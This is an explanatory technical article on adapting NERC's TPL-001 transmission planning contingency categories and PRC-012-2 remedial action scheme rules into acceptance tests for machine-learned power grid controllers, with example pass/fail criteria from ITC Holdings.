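# Using NERC's transmission planning contingencies to test learned grid controllers

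## Contingencies, the planning standard and learned controllers

A contingency is the unplanned loss or failure of one or more elements of a power grid, for example when lightning strikes a line, insulation fails inside a transformer, or a generator shuts down automatically. In the United States and much of Canada, the organisations that plan the high-voltage grid must show every year that their planned network would withstand a published list of such failures. The list is part of TPL-001, a standard that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. The standard sorts its cases into categories P0 to P7 and adds a group of extreme events.

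Researchers have been training machine-learning systems to run parts of a grid. A learned controller is a control policy whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from written rules. It is hard to approve in the usual way because there are no rules for an engineer to read and check. A grid company would instead want an acceptance test, which is a fixed set of cases, with pass rules stated in advance, that the controller must meet before it goes into service. The TPL-001 categories look like a ready-made candidate, but whether they are a good one depends on what the standard contains and what the controllers do.

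### Losing one element, and losing two

Power flowing from a generator to a customer divides among all available paths in proportions that depend on the lines' electrical properties. When one line drops out, its share shifts onto the others faster than a person could react. The extra flow may push a second line past its facility rating, which is the maximum loading allowed for the equipment (often with a higher emergency value for a limited time). If that line sags into a tree or its protection disconnects it, its flow shifts too. Engineers call an uncontrolled spread of outages like this cascading. NERC's formal definition, which FERC (2020) quotes in its order on TPL-001-5, adds that the interruption is widespread and cannot be contained within an area that studies set beforehand.

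Single failures are routine on a large grid, and nobody can prevent them all. Planners therefore aim for a network in which no single failure can start a cascade. They call this N-1, where N is the full set of elements in the intact system.

A small example shows how N-1 differs from two harder contingencies, N-2 and N-1-1. Three identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, run from a power station to a city and share a flow of 180 MW equally, so each carries 60 MW. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, so the system survives N-1, the loss of one element from an intact system. If a second line fails before operators respond, the last line has to carry 180 MW and is badly overloaded. This is N-2, the loss of two elements with no system adjustment in between. N-1-1 is the loss of one element, then system adjustments, then the loss of a second element. If operators have half an hour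 between the two failures, they can start a generator inside the city and reduce the power station's output until the two remaining lines carry only 100 MW in total. The second failure then leaves the last line exactly at its limit.

The same three lines show why planners don't simply demand N-2 everywhere. With N-1 as the rule they can carry 200 MW between them, and with N-2 as the rule only 100 MW. Half the capacity would sit idle as insurance against two unrelated failures in quick succession. N-1-1 is a compromise: the full 200 MW stays available on an ordinary day, provided that operators can bring the flow down to 100 MW after a first failure and before a second. (Real grids are messier than this. Lines differ, and voltage or stability can give out before any line overloads.)

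### Who writes TPL-001 and who must comply

FERC explains that Section 215 of the Federal Power Act requires it to certify one organisation to develop mandatory and enforceable reliability standards, subject to FERC's review. NERC is that organisation. Congress made NERC's standards enforceable through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, according to *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) in the trade magazine POWER. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard. In July 2026, it gave NERC until 31 December to file one or more standards on data centres and other large computing loads.

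The current edition of TPL-001, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, binds transmission planners, which each plan one part of the network, and planning coordinators, which coordinate those plans across a wider area. PolicyRisk's *FERC Asks for Input on Beefing Up Grid Against Wild Weather* (2026), a summary of a FERC notice, counts 62 planning coordinators and 204 transmission planners on NERC's registry. A company that sells grid controllers has no duties under TPL-001, so anyone who tests a controller against the standard's contingency categories is using them for a new purpose.

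Each planner and coordinator must prepare a planning assessment every year. It starts from a computer model of the grid as it should stand in a future year, with existing and planned equipment, load forecasts, contracted power transfers and the resources needed to serve the load. The assessment then draws on three kinds of analysis:

- Steady-state analysis computes line flows and voltages once the network has settled after an outage.
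- Stability analysis simulates the seconds after a disturbance, when generators can swing out of step with one another and voltages can fail to recover.
- Short-circuit analysis checks whether circuit breakers, the switches that cut off a fault, can interrupt the current that they would face.

For the steady-state part, planners study peak load in year one or two and again in year five, an off-peak case within the first five years, and one peak case further out. They need to simulate only the outages they expect to have the more severe effects, and they keep a list of these on file with their reasons. Planners may use a past study instead of a new one if it is no more than five years old and nothing material has changed since (older ones need a technical justification). If a study shows that the grid would miss the required performance in a planning event (P0 to P7), the assessment must include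 a corrective action plan, such as a new line, a change to the protection equipment, automatic tripping of a generator, or an operating procedure. Planners then send the results to their neighbours within 90 days.

### The categories

Some vocabulary helps with the list. A fault is a short circuit. A bus is the set of conductors in a substation where lines and transformers meet. A protection system consists of the relays, communications and wiring that detect a fault and open the right breakers. Table 1 of the standard defines these cases:

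- **P0:** the intact system, with no outage.
- **P1:** loss of one generator, line, transformer, shunt device (equipment such as a capacitor bank that supports voltage) or pole of a direct-current line.
- **P2:** one end of a line section opening without a fault, or a fault on a bus section or inside a breaker.
- **P3:** loss of a generator, then system adjustments, then loss of one more element.
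- **P4:** a fault plus a breaker that sticks closed, so that other breakers must clear the fault and more equipment goes out with it.
- **P5:** a fault plus the failure of a protection component that has no backup.
- **P6:** loss of a line, transformer, shunt device or direct-current pole, then system adjustments, then loss of another.
- **P7:** loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a direct-current line.
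- **Extreme events:** rarer and more severe cases, such as the loss of a whole substation or power station, a wildfire or a successful cyber attack.

The N-numbers correspond only roughly to this list. P1 is N-1, and P3 and P6 are both N-1-1. N-2 covers both P7, in which two circuits on a shared tower fail, and extreme events in which two unrelated elements fail before any adjustment. NERC counts initiating events rather than the equipment lost, so it calls P2 a "single contingency" even though a fault on a bus section can disconnect everything attached to it.

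### Which version applies

Four standards, TPL-001 to TPL-004, previously covered transmission planning, from the intact system to extreme events. NERC's board adopted a merged version in August 2011. In April 2012, FERC proposed to send it back over a footnote about when planners may rely on cutting off customers. NERC rewrote the footnote, and FERC approved the revised standard as TPL-001-4 on 17 October 2013.

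FERC approved the next edition, TPL-001-5, in January 2020 and a corrected text, TPL-001-5.1, that June. The new edition covers single points of failure in protection systems in more detail, specifying which relays, communication links, battery supplies and control circuits planners must consider when they study P5. It took effect on 1 July 2023, the duty to write corrective action plans for P5 events followed on 1 July 2025, and the standard becomes fully enforceable on 1 July 2029, according to *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation for Texas RE, the regional body that monitors compliance in most of Texas. A grid model from 2026 may therefore contain P5 weaknesses that its planners have identified but not yet fixed, so if a controller fails a P5 case on such a model, the cause could be the grid rather than the controller.

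A further edition, TPL-001-6, is being developed in response to FERC's Order No. 901 of October 2023, which concerns inverter-based resources (solar farms, wind farms and batteries that connect to the grid through power electronics). A notice in the Federal Register (2026) restates the Commission's concern that such plants may cut their output or disconnect when voltage or frequency varies. Coyne gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the final ballot. Texas RE's *NERC Standards Review Forum (NSRF) Public Meeting Agenda* (2026) reports 87.51% approval and lists adoption by NERC's board at its October 2026 meeting as the next step. The deadline for filing with FERC is 4 November 2026, according to NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* (2025).

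Whether Table 1 changes is less clear. WECC (2025), Texas RE's counterpart for the western grid, published slides of possible revisions in July 2025. They include better models of inverter-based plants, updated stress conditions "where necessary", and assessments that cover whether those plants stay connected through a disturbance. All of this bears mainly on the models and conditions that go into a study. It would be possible to do it without touching the list of outages, but the slides predate the drafting, and the ballot reports give votes and dates without describing the table. The safe course is to treat a match between the two tables as unconfirmed and compare them line by line before reusing a set of test cases. TPL-001-5.1 stays in force until a successor takes effect, which last time took more than three years from FERC's approval. The category names from here on refer to TPL-001-5.1.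 (Extreme heat and cold have a standard of their own, TPL-008-1.)

### What learned controllers do

Many learned controllers for grids are trained with reinforcement learning, by trial and error in a simulator. The policy is usually a neural network that takes in measurements such as line flows, voltages and switch positions and outputs an action. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a numerical reward, which the designers define to be higher when, for example, lines stay within their ratings and customers keep their supply. Over many simulated runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The main reason for a demanding test is that this training does not guarantee good behaviour after an outage it never included.

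The controllers differ in what they act on and how fast. Some switch the grid's topology. Many substations have two bus bars, and operators can connect each line, generator or load to either one. Moving connections between the bars changes where current can flow, which can relieve an overloaded line without burning extra fuel. But a substation with ten connections and two bars has 2⁹ = 512 distinct arrangements, and two such substations together have 262,144. Operators can't work through that many by hand while a line is overheating, so a policy that quickly proposes a good arrangement would be useful.

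Other controllers redispatch generators, raising the output of some and lowering that of others. Redispatch costs money, and generators can only change output so fast. Topology switching and redispatch both take place over minutes, and some policies combine them.

Emergency load shedding has to happen within seconds. After a fault, the motors in air conditioners can stall and draw heavy current, which holds the voltage down even after breakers clear the fault. A conventional relay disconnects a preset block of customers once the voltage has stayed below a threshold for a preset time. A learned policy can instead take in voltages from many places several times a second and set how much load to cut at each one. Either method has to cut enough load to avoid a voltage collapse without blacking out customers unnecessarily. Learned voltage control adjusts generators, inverters and capacitor banks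 instead of disconnecting customers. It works on a similar timescale, although some equipment, such as tap-changing transformers, takes longer to respond.

These speeds determine which studies are useful for testing a controller. Protection normally clears a transmission fault in around a tenth of a second, so a controller that acts every few minutes does not affect what happens during the fault. Its effect appears in steady-state analysis, which models the network after it has settled. A load-shedding policy needs a stability simulation, because even steady-state results with no violations would provide almost no evidence about how it performs.

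### Why the categories are a tempting test

Research groups often choose their own test scenarios, and they can easily, without meaning to, pick outages that their controller handles well. Controller developers did not choose the contents of Table 1. The table is public, so a vendor, a utility and a regulator can all work from the same definitions. The industry that has to comply with it has also agreed to it, because organisations with a stake vote on each revision. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026), for example, records the council's vote in favour of TPL-001-6 in an earlier round that spring.

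The standard requires every transmission planner to keep a grid model and a list of severe contingencies with reasons for including them, so a utility that wants to test a controller can start from files it already has. However, planners use those files to judge a whole planned network, and the controller would be only one part of it.

The categories also run roughly in order of difficulty, from the intact system through single failures and overlapping failures to disasters. NERC treats omitting the most basic categories from steady-state studies as more serious. A planner who omits P0 or P1 commits a "severe" violation, while one who omits a single category from P2 to P7 commits a "moderate" one. A developer could report a controller's results by category. "Passes P1, fails P6" would have a definite meaning for any transmission planner in North America, unlike an average score on a home-made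 benchmark.

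## Deciding what part the controller plays in the study

TPL-001 studies model the grid years ahead, and many of their models include lines that nobody has built yet. A utility that wants to switch on a learned controller next month is testing a single device on the grid in service today. If a case fails, the utility leaves the controller off, whereas a planner has to find a fix, such as a new line.

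A policy trained on today's network usually takes a fixed set of measurements as input. A year-five model with two more lines and one fewer power station has different measurements, so the policy may not run on it without retraining, and a retrained policy needs its own test. Some neural networks accept grids of varying size, but their behaviour on a new layout still needs checking. The acceptance test should therefore use a near-term model that engineers have corrected to match the grid in service. Year-five cases are still useful for estimating how soon the controller will need replacing.

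The tester also has to decide where the controller goes in the simulation. TPL-001-5.1 has three places for it, which differ in what the controller may do and how long it has to do it.

### Automatic control, system adjustment or corrective action

The first option is to treat the controller as one of the grid's automatic controls. Part 3.3 of the standard, for steady-state studies, and Part 4.3, for stability studies, require planners to simulate the removal of everything that protection and other automatic controls would disconnect "without operator intervention". Planners must also simulate the expected operation of devices that regulate the grid. NERC's steady-state examples include tap-changing transformers and switched capacitors, and its stability examples include the excitation controls that hold a generator's voltage steady. A learned voltage controller belongs in this group, as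 does a load-shedding policy that disconnects customers by itself. In a stability study, the controller has to act within the few seconds after a fault. A steady-state study shows only the settled result, so the tester has to check separately that the controller would reach that result before equipment overheats or trips.

A learned controller's operation is hard to predict. A planner can predict a tap changer's operation from its settings, which might move it up one step if voltage stays below a threshold for 30 seconds. A neural network has no such settings, so the only reliable way to find its response in a given case is to run the trained policy inside the simulation, feed it simulated measurements at each step and apply its outputs. The simulated version must also match the one that will go into service, including its weights, its input scaling and any filter that blocks forbidden actions.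 A simplified stand-in, such as a table of typical responses, would leave out the odd responses that the test is meant to find.

A controller can instead supply system adjustments, the planned changes that follow an outage. Note e to Table 1 allows redispatch and changes to the network's configuration if operators can complete them within the time that the facility ratings permit. Policies that switch topology or redispatch generators over several minutes fit here, whether they act alone or send proposals to an operator. (How adjustments work between two outages is a subject for a later section.)

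The time limit covers everything from measurement to finished action. Suppose a line can carry 100 MW indefinitely and 120 MW for 15 minutes, and an outage pushes it to 115 MW. The policy proposes lowering a generator that can ramp at 2 MW a minute, and each megawatt of reduction takes half a megawatt off the line. If the ramp starts at once, the line is back at 100 MW after 15 minutes. If an operator first spends five minutes checking the same proposal, the line is still carrying 105 MW when the 15 minutes are up, and the case fails.

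In the categories that cite footnote 9 to the table, an adjustment may curtail firm transmission service (contracted power transfers) only by redispatching resources that are obligated to redispatch. Equipment inside and outside the planner's region must stay within its ratings, and the redispatch may not interrupt other customers' supply. Many training simulators let a policy adjust any generator's output within its physical limits, so the policy may learn to depend on plants that the operator has no right to call on. The tester should remove those plants from the policy's list of actions before the test starts.

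Third, the controller could be part of a corrective action plan. Part 2.7.1 lets planners include "new technologies" among the remedies, and a learned controller could be one. It would still act either automatically or through operators, and its speed would depend on the problem it fixes. Tripping a generator to stop the rest of its power station from losing synchronism takes a fraction of a second, while relieving an overheating line may take ten minutes.

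More depends on the controller in this third role. If a controller only saves fuel, operators can switch it off whenever it performs badly. If they switch off one that a corrective action plan relies on, the grid no longer meets its requirement, so the utility needs a backup or an operating limit ready. Planners also have to review the plan in every annual assessment.

The tester should write down the controller's role before running any cases, because a controller that passes in one role may fail in another. A policy that gives an operator good advice within ten minutes may be useless as an automatic control that must act within ten seconds.

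### When the controller counts as a Remedial Action Scheme

Some automatic controllers fall under a second standard, PRC-012-2, because they count as Remedial Action Schemes (RAS). NERC's glossary defines a RAS as a scheme "designed to detect predetermined System conditions and automatically take corrective actions", such as tripping generation or load or reconfiguring the network. A simple RAS might monitor the two lines leaving a power station and trip a generator as soon as either fails. The text of the standard, NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), requires the owner of a RAS to get approval before putting it into service.

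The word "automatically" seems to exclude a policy that only makes proposals for an operator to approve. The glossary also excludes a list of routine controls, including generator excitation, so a policy that replaces one generator's voltage regulator probably isn't a RAS. Load shedding is less clear-cut. NERC's *Proposed Definition of “Remedial Action Scheme” (RAS)* (2014) reproduces an older definition that excluded all undervoltage load shedding, but PRC-012-2 gives a centrally controlled undervoltage load-shedding scheme as an example of a RAS. A learned policy that collects voltages from many substations and decides centrally how much load to cut fits that description fairly well.

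"Predetermined" is harder to apply to a learned controller. In a conventional scheme, an engineer writes the trigger, such as "if this line opens while its flow exceeds 500 MW, trip unit 2". A neural network's triggers are implicit in thousands or millions of weights. On a narrow reading, nobody determined them in advance, so the policy isn't a RAS and needs no RAS review. That reading would exempt the schemes that are hardest to inspect, which is a strange result for a reliability standard.

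A broader reading is that training determines the conditions. Once engineers freeze the weights, a policy with no random element or memory always produces the same output from the same measurements, so the conditions that trigger it are fixed before it goes into service, even though nobody has listed them. This reading seems better because NERC accepts RAS that respond to system conditions without reference to any specific contingency, and it accepts logic ranging from a few wired relay contacts to "much more complex logic processing". But NERC's guidance also expects the owner to identify the triggering conditions, and a file of weights wouldn't satisfy many reviewers. The broader reading also doesn't work for a policy that continues to learn in service, since its triggers would drift after approval.

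Owners could avoid the argument by adding a written arming condition, so that the policy's output takes effect only when, say, one of ten listed lines is out or some line exceeds 95% of its rating. The triggers would then be predetermined under any interpretation, and the learned part would only choose the response. But the policy could no longer act early. If most of its benefit comes from rearranging the network before a line nears its limit, there would be much less reason to install it.

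### What PRC-012-2 requires

FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) approved PRC-012-2, which took effect on 1 January 2021, according to Coyne. The owner of a new remedial action scheme (RAS) must first send a description of it to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees real-time reliability across a wide area. The coordinator has four calendar months to review the scheme, unless the two agree on a different schedule, and the owner must resolve every reliability issue it finds. NERC gave this job to the reliability coordinator partly because it is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. For the same reason, someone other than the developer should choose the cases for an acceptance test.

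The owner must repeat the review after changing the scheme's logic, unless the change corrects an error. NERC's guidance treats moving a trigger from 500 MW to 450 MW as a minor adjustment that needs no new review. Retraining a neural network would be hard to describe as minor, because it can change the response to every input. A vendor that retrains its policy each month could therefore face a review of up to four months each time. The options are to freeze the policy for long periods or to automate most of the review, and a fixed acceptance test would help with the automation.

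Once a RAS is in service, the planning coordinator must evaluate it at least every five years. Owners must run a functional test at least every six years (twelve for schemes with limited impact). They have 120 days to analyse each operation and each failure to operate when expected. These intervals suit a relay with a fixed threshold, whose response remains predictable as the network changes. A learned policy may respond unpredictably to flow patterns that its training didn't include, and a new line or a closed power station can produce such patterns within months. Its owner would do better to repeat the test after each significant change to the grid.

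The five-year evaluation contains two tests that carry over well to learned controllers. One concerns failure to operate. If a single component of the RAS fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still meet the TPL-001 requirements for the event the scheme was meant to handle. In NERC's example, a power station would become unstable after a three-phase fault, a P1 event, so a RAS trips one generating unit to keep the others stable. If one failed relay stopped the RAS from acting, the station would become unstable and the grid would fail the P1 requirements. This test is also a precedent for an acceptance test based on TPL-001, since NERC already applies the performance requirements in Table 1 to the design of a single scheme.

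The other test covers inadvertent operation, in which a malfunction makes the scheme act when it shouldn't. The grid must remain stable without cascading, and loadings and voltages must stay within limits. A limited-impact RAS, one that could not cause cascading or instability however it failed, is exempt from both single-component tests. Planners must keep checking that it still qualifies.

Both tests leave a gap when the controller is a learned policy, because they apply only when something breaks. NERC considers only inadvertent operation caused by the malfunction of a single component, and it suggests duplicate components and voting schemes as protection. A learned policy can output a harmful action while all of its hardware works. Three identical copies would output the same harmful action, so voting would not block it. Separately trained policies might disagree more often, but if they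 all trained in one simulator, they could share its errors. An acceptance test therefore has to cover bad decisions as well as broken equipment.

### Testing the controller's own failures

The table turns these concerns into cases that a tester can add to each contingency study.

| Failure | How to simulate it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Block the controller's output after an outage that needs a response | The grid still meets the TPL-001 requirements for that event, with the help of a backup if there is one |
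| Wrong action | Apply the most harmful action open to the controller while the grid is intact | The grid stays stable without cascading, and loadings and voltages stay within limits |
| Late action | Lengthen the delay between measurement and action in steps | The requirements hold at the longest delay that engineers expect in service |
| Stale measurements | Freeze one input, then one substation's inputs, then all of them, at their values before the outage | The controller stops or hands over to a backup, and the grid still meets the requirements |
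| Missing measurements | Remove the same inputs instead of freezing them | As for stale measurements |

The rules for no action and wrong action come almost directly from PRC-012-2. The other cases extend two points in its review material. The reviewer checks that a scheme's timing suits its purpose, and NERC advises that a lost or noisy communication channel should not cause a false operation.

Finding the most harmful action takes the most work. For a conventional RAS, NERC notes that the worst case is often all the programmed actions happening together, so one simulation may be enough. A topology policy has no equivalent case to simulate. With 512 arrangements for each ten-connection substation, three substations have about 134 million combinations. Checking them all for a single operating state would take more than four years at one second per simulation. If a fixed rule outside the neural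 network lets the policy change only one substation at a time, about 1,500 simulations cover every possible first mistake, and they take less than half an hour. The rule also has to require a pause between changes, because several bad moves in a row could reach arrangements the tester never checked.

Load shedding is simpler because the worst unneeded action is usually to disconnect the maximum amount everywhere. The tester should also try large cuts in one area, which can push power onto lines elsewhere. A fixed cap on shedding, enforced outside the learned controller, limits the damage and gives the tester a definite case to run. The cap must still allow enough shedding to stop a real voltage collapse, so results from running the worst faults without the controller help to set it.

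The study should test stale data as a separate case because it can look normal. In the earlier three-line example, frozen inputs would still show 60 MW on every line after one had failed and the other two had risen to 90 MW. A policy that receives these numbers may fail to account for how close the remaining lines are to their limits, or it may switch more power towards the failed line. The usual defence is a time-stamp check that disables the controller when its data is too old. The tester should run the policy with this check in place, since the two will go into service together, and then set the age of the data just below the cut-off, so that the check doesn't disable the controller.

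A controller can also fail partway through a sequence of actions. It might open one breaker and lose communication before closing the next, leaving the substation in an arrangement that neither the policy nor the operator selected. Blocking the output from the start of the case would miss this failure, so for policies that act in several steps, the tester should block the output after each step in turn.

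### Running each case three times

A planned grid should pass most planning events without a learned controller, because planners have to provide a corrective action plan wherever it wouldn't. A policy that never did anything could therefore pass almost every case in a planner's TPL-001 file, and its developer could report a success rate of 98% or 99% that was due to the grid and its existing controls.

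The remedy is to run every case three times, with the same starting state, outage and time limits:

- **No controller:** remove both the learned controller and whatever does the same job today. Leave protection and all other automatic controls in place.
- **Existing control:** restore today's relay, RAS or operating procedure.
- **Learned controller:** install the policy with its filters and backups, exactly as it would go into service.

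The no-controller run has a precedent. In its guidance, NERC asks RAS owners to identify the conditions that would result if the scheme took no action.

The three results together are much more informative than a pass rate. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cases, and the grid passes 940 with no controller. The existing control passes those 940 and 45 of the other 60, for a total of 985. The learned controller passes 54 of the 60 but fails four of the 940, for a total of 990. Its overall pass rate is higher, 99.0% to 98.5%, and it does clearly better on the 60 hard cases. But it also caused violations in four outages that were harmless without it. A utility could reasonably reject the controller for that alone, or ask for a rule that keeps it inactive in such cases and then repeat the test.

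When all three runs pass, the case shows only that the controller did no harm. That result is still useful because inadvertent operation is a concern, but the tester should report these cases separately. The runs may also differ in how close equipment came to its limits, how many switches moved and how much generation the controller redispatched. A policy that keeps the same margins with a third of the switching may be worth having even though its pass rate is no better.

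Existing control can be hard to represent when human operators carry it out, because they use judgement as well as written procedures. A simulation that leaves out their judgement makes the learned controller look better than it is. Researchers can instead have experienced operators work through a sample of the cases on a training simulator. They can also compare the controller with an optimisation program that searches for the cheapest permitted adjustment. The program probably does better than a busy operator, so it sets a stricter standard.

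If the old undervoltage relays stay in service as backup to a learned load-shedding policy, they belong in the third run, but some of its passes may be due to them. The simulation log should record which device acted first and how much load each one disconnected, because a pass that depended mostly on the relays is evidence for the relays rather than the policy.

### Guidance on machine learning in grid operations

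Neither TPL-001-5.1 nor PRC-012-2 has any requirement specific to machine learning, and new binding rules don't appear to be close. Coyne's August 2026 list of open or recently posted NERC projects includes none on machine learning in operations. The closest is about computing loads, which concerns data centres as customers of the grid. A project on third-party cloud services might affect a learned controller that runs on a vendor's servers. NERC also publishes non-binding white papers and guidelines, which wouldn't appear on a list of standards projects, so a utility should look for those before it settles its test.

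*Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* responded to a US Department of Energy request, in a 2024 docket, for information on how artificial intelligence could improve the grid's reliability, security, operations and planning. Because the comments are only a reply to a consultation, they create no duties for utilities and set no test for a controller.

Grid operators' own documents give a better idea of present practice. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, describes real-time machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as decision support, with software providing insights and recommendations and operators making the decisions. In TPL-001 terms, a controller used that way would supply system adjustments, and the time the operator took to check them would count against the controller's deadline.

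## Turning each category into a pass or fail rule

The tester needs a rule for judging each simulated outage, and Table 1 of TPL-001-5.1 supplies most of it. For each category, the table gives the state of the grid beforehand, the event, the fault to simulate, and whether planners may interrupt firm transmission service or cut off customers. Each planner sets its own voltage limits and criteria for instability, so the same controller can pass at one utility and fail at another.

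### What Table 1 allows

The standard divides equipment into extra-high voltage (EHV), above 300 kV, and high voltage (HV), 300 kV and below. A three-phase fault short-circuits all three conductors of a circuit, while a single-phase fault connects one of them to ground. A bus-tie breaker joins two sections of bus.

The standard also distinguishes two kinds of load loss. Consequential load loss happens when protection removes the equipment that feeds some customers, as when a village's only line fails. Planners may accept it in every category except P0. FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (2013), the order that approved TPL-001-4, describes non-consequential load loss as the removal, by any means, of firm load that the lost equipment did not directly serve. A relay, an operator or a learned policy can cause it.

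The table below summarizes NERC's requirements for P0 to P7. "Redispatch only" refers to the footnote 9 rule about plants obligated to redispatch. "Footnote 12 only" refers to an exception for at most 75 MW of load, with public review.

| Category | Starting condition | Event | Fault | Level | Interrupt firm service? | Non-consequential load loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Intact | None | None | Both | No | No |
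| P1 | Intact | Loss of a generator, line, transformer, shunt device or direct-current (DC) pole | Three-phase (single-phase for a DC pole) | Both | Redispatch only | Footnote 12 only |
| P2.1 | Intact | One end of a line section opens | None | Both | Redispatch only | Footnote 12 only |
| P2.2, P2.3 | Intact | Fault on a bus section, or inside a breaker that is not a bus-tie | Single-phase | EHV | Redispatch only | No |
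| P2.2, P2.3 | Intact | As above | Single-phase | HV | Yes | Yes |
| P2.4 | Intact | Fault inside a bus-tie breaker | Single-phase | Both | Yes | Yes |
| P3 | Generator out, then system adjustments | As P1 | As P1 | Both | Redispatch only | Footnote 12 only |
| P4.1–P4.5 | Intact | Fault, and a breaker that is not a bus-tie sticks | Single-phase | EHV | Redispatch only | No |
| P4.1–P4.5 | Intact | As above | Single-phase | HV | Yes | Yes |
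| P4.6 | Intact | Bus fault, and a bus-tie breaker sticks | Single-phase | Both | Yes | Yes |
| P5 | Intact | Fault, and a protection component without a backup fails | Single-phase | EHV | Redispatch only | No |
| P5 | Intact | As above | Single-phase | HV | Yes | Yes |
| P6 | Line, transformer, shunt device or DC pole out, then system adjustments | Loss of another of these | Three-phase (single-phase for a DC pole) | Both | Yes | Yes |
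| P7 | Intact | Loss of two adjacent circuits on shared towers, or of both poles of a DC line | Single-phase | Both | Yes | Yes |

The rules generally allow more load loss for rarer events, though not evenly. Single lines and generators fail often, so P1 allows no load loss except under footnote 12. P3 has the same rule even though it involves two outages, presumably because some generator is out of service on most days. P6 and P7 allow load loss at any voltage. In P4, P5 and parts of P2, whether load loss is allowed depends on whether the equipment is EHV or HV, probably because an EHV line carries much more power, so the network around it has to be sturdier.

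The EHV rows of P2, P4 and P5 have a plain "No" without footnote 12, which leads to an odd result. A planner who completes the public review may rely on cutting 20 MW after the simple loss of a 345 kV line, but not on cutting any load after a fault on the same line with a stuck breaker, a rarer and more severe event. A tester who assumes that each category is more lenient than the one before will get these rows wrong.

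### Finding the voltage level and the fault

Many events remove equipment at several voltages. Under footnote 1, the lowest voltage among the removed elements determines whether the EHV or the HV rule applies. Most transformers are classified by their low-side winding voltage, but generators and the transformers that connect them to the grid are classified by the grid-side voltage. If a stuck breaker at a 345 kV substation also takes out a 345/138 kV transformer, the event counts as HV and planners may drop load.

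A topology policy makes this rule ambiguous because it can also remove elements. Suppose an event removes only 345 kV lines and the policy then opens a 138 kV line to relieve an overload. If that line counted as a removed element, the policy's own action would make the test less strict. The tester should determine the voltage level only from the elements that protection removes, regardless of what the controller does next.

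Fault type matters only in stability simulations, since a steady-state study starts after protection has cleared the fault. Under footnote 2 of the standard, meeting the criteria after a three-phase fault is sufficient evidence that the grid also meets them after a single-phase fault. This works for conventional equipment because a single-phase fault disturbs the grid less. It is less safe for a learned controller, which might have trained mostly on three-phase faults and might misread the unbalanced voltages of a single-phase one. The tester should run the fault type listed in the table and treat the three-phase run as an extra.

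### Conditions that apply in every category

After every planning event, the grid must remain stable, without cascading or uncontrolled islanding, which is the unplanned separation of part of the network that then runs on its own. Equipment must stay within the applicable facility ratings. Steady-state voltages and the voltage change caused by the outage must stay within the planner's limits. In stability studies, the voltage must also recover acceptably from the fault.

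P0 has only a steady-state test, and it is the one category where even consequential load loss is a failure. A learned controller can fail it by acting when nothing is wrong, so the tester should run the policy on the intact grid for a while and check that every customer still has supply at the end.

Part 4.1 of the standard adds rules for generators. Large generators on an interconnected grid rotate in step, but a fault can accelerate one so much that it loses synchronism, meaning it slips out of step with the others. In P1, no generating unit may lose synchronism. A unit disconnected by fault clearing or a Remedial Action Scheme (RAS) doesn't count as having done so, which is another reason to settle whether a generator-tripping policy is a RAS before testing it.

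The rule is weaker for P2 to P7. A generator may fall out of step, provided that the disturbance doesn't trip any transmission equipment beyond the unit and its direct connections. Some relays estimate the distance to a fault from the ratio of voltage to current. That ratio swings while a generator slips, and it can briefly look like a short circuit on a healthy line. If a relay then opens the line, the disturbance spreads beyond the generator.

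The last rule in Part 4.1 concerns oscillations. After a disturbance, power can surge back and forth between groups of generators, and in P1 to P7 the surges must die away at a rate the planner considers acceptable. A controller that reacts to each surge slightly too late can strengthen the oscillation, so a fast-acting policy must meet this rule even if every line is within its rating.

### Limits that each planner sets

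The standard sets few numerical limits for these categories. Under Requirement R5, each planner must have criteria for steady-state voltage, for the change in voltage after an outage and for voltage recovery. The recovery criterion must include at least a low voltage level and a maximum time below it. Under Requirement R6, planners must document how they identify cascading, voltage instability and uncontrolled islanding. For both requirements, the only violation in the compliance tables is lacking criteria or failing to document them, so a planner can comply with either loose or tight limits.

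ITC Holdings (2025), which owns several US transmission companies, publishes the limits it uses. Its two Michigan companies, ITCTransmission and METC, share one set of limits, and ITC Midwest has another. The voltage limits are in per unit (pu), a fraction of the nominal voltage, so 0.92 pu on a 345 kV line is about 317 kV.

| Limit | Michigan companies | ITC Midwest |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage, intact grid | 0.97 to 1.07 pu | 0.95 to 1.05 pu |
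| Voltage after P1 to P7 | 0.92 to 1.07 pu | 0.93 to 1.10 pu |
| Load loss, HV bus fault (P2.2) | 100 MW | None |
| Load loss, HV stuck breaker (P4) | 300 MW | None |
| Load loss, P6 and P7 | 300 MW | None |
| Fault simulated in P4 | Two phases to ground | One phase to ground |

(Some individual buses, and some voltage classes such as 765 kV, have limits of their own.)

Neither set of criteria is stricter in every case. A controller that leaves a bus at 0.925 pu after an outage passes in Michigan and fails at ITC Midwest, while one that leaves it at 1.08 pu fails in Michigan and passes at ITC Midwest. ITC Midwest prohibits load loss in several categories where NERC's table allows it, which is legitimate because the table sets a minimum. But the Michigan companies simulate a more severe fault in P4. A result such as "passes P4" therefore needs the name of the utility whose criteria the tester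 used.

The other criteria are the same for all three companies. Voltage may not stay below 0.70 pu for more than half a second, measured after the fault clears and the first swing passes. It must be back above the steady-state minimum within eight seconds of the fault clearing. Oscillations between 0.1 and 2 cycles per second need a damping ratio of at least 3%, so each swing is roughly a sixth smaller than the one before. ITC Holdings also goes beyond Part 4.1 by forbidding any loss of synchronism in P1 to P7, with case-by-case exceptions outside P1.

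Cascading also has a numerical definition. It occurs if three or more additional lines or transformers trip after the initial event. It also occurs if at least one more trips and the result is a loss of 1,000 MW of load or 2,000 MW of generation, not counting what the initial event disconnected. A tester applying this to a topology policy has to separate equipment that protection tripped from equipment that the policy opened on purpose. Otherwise, a policy that deliberately opens three lines would appear to have started a cascade.

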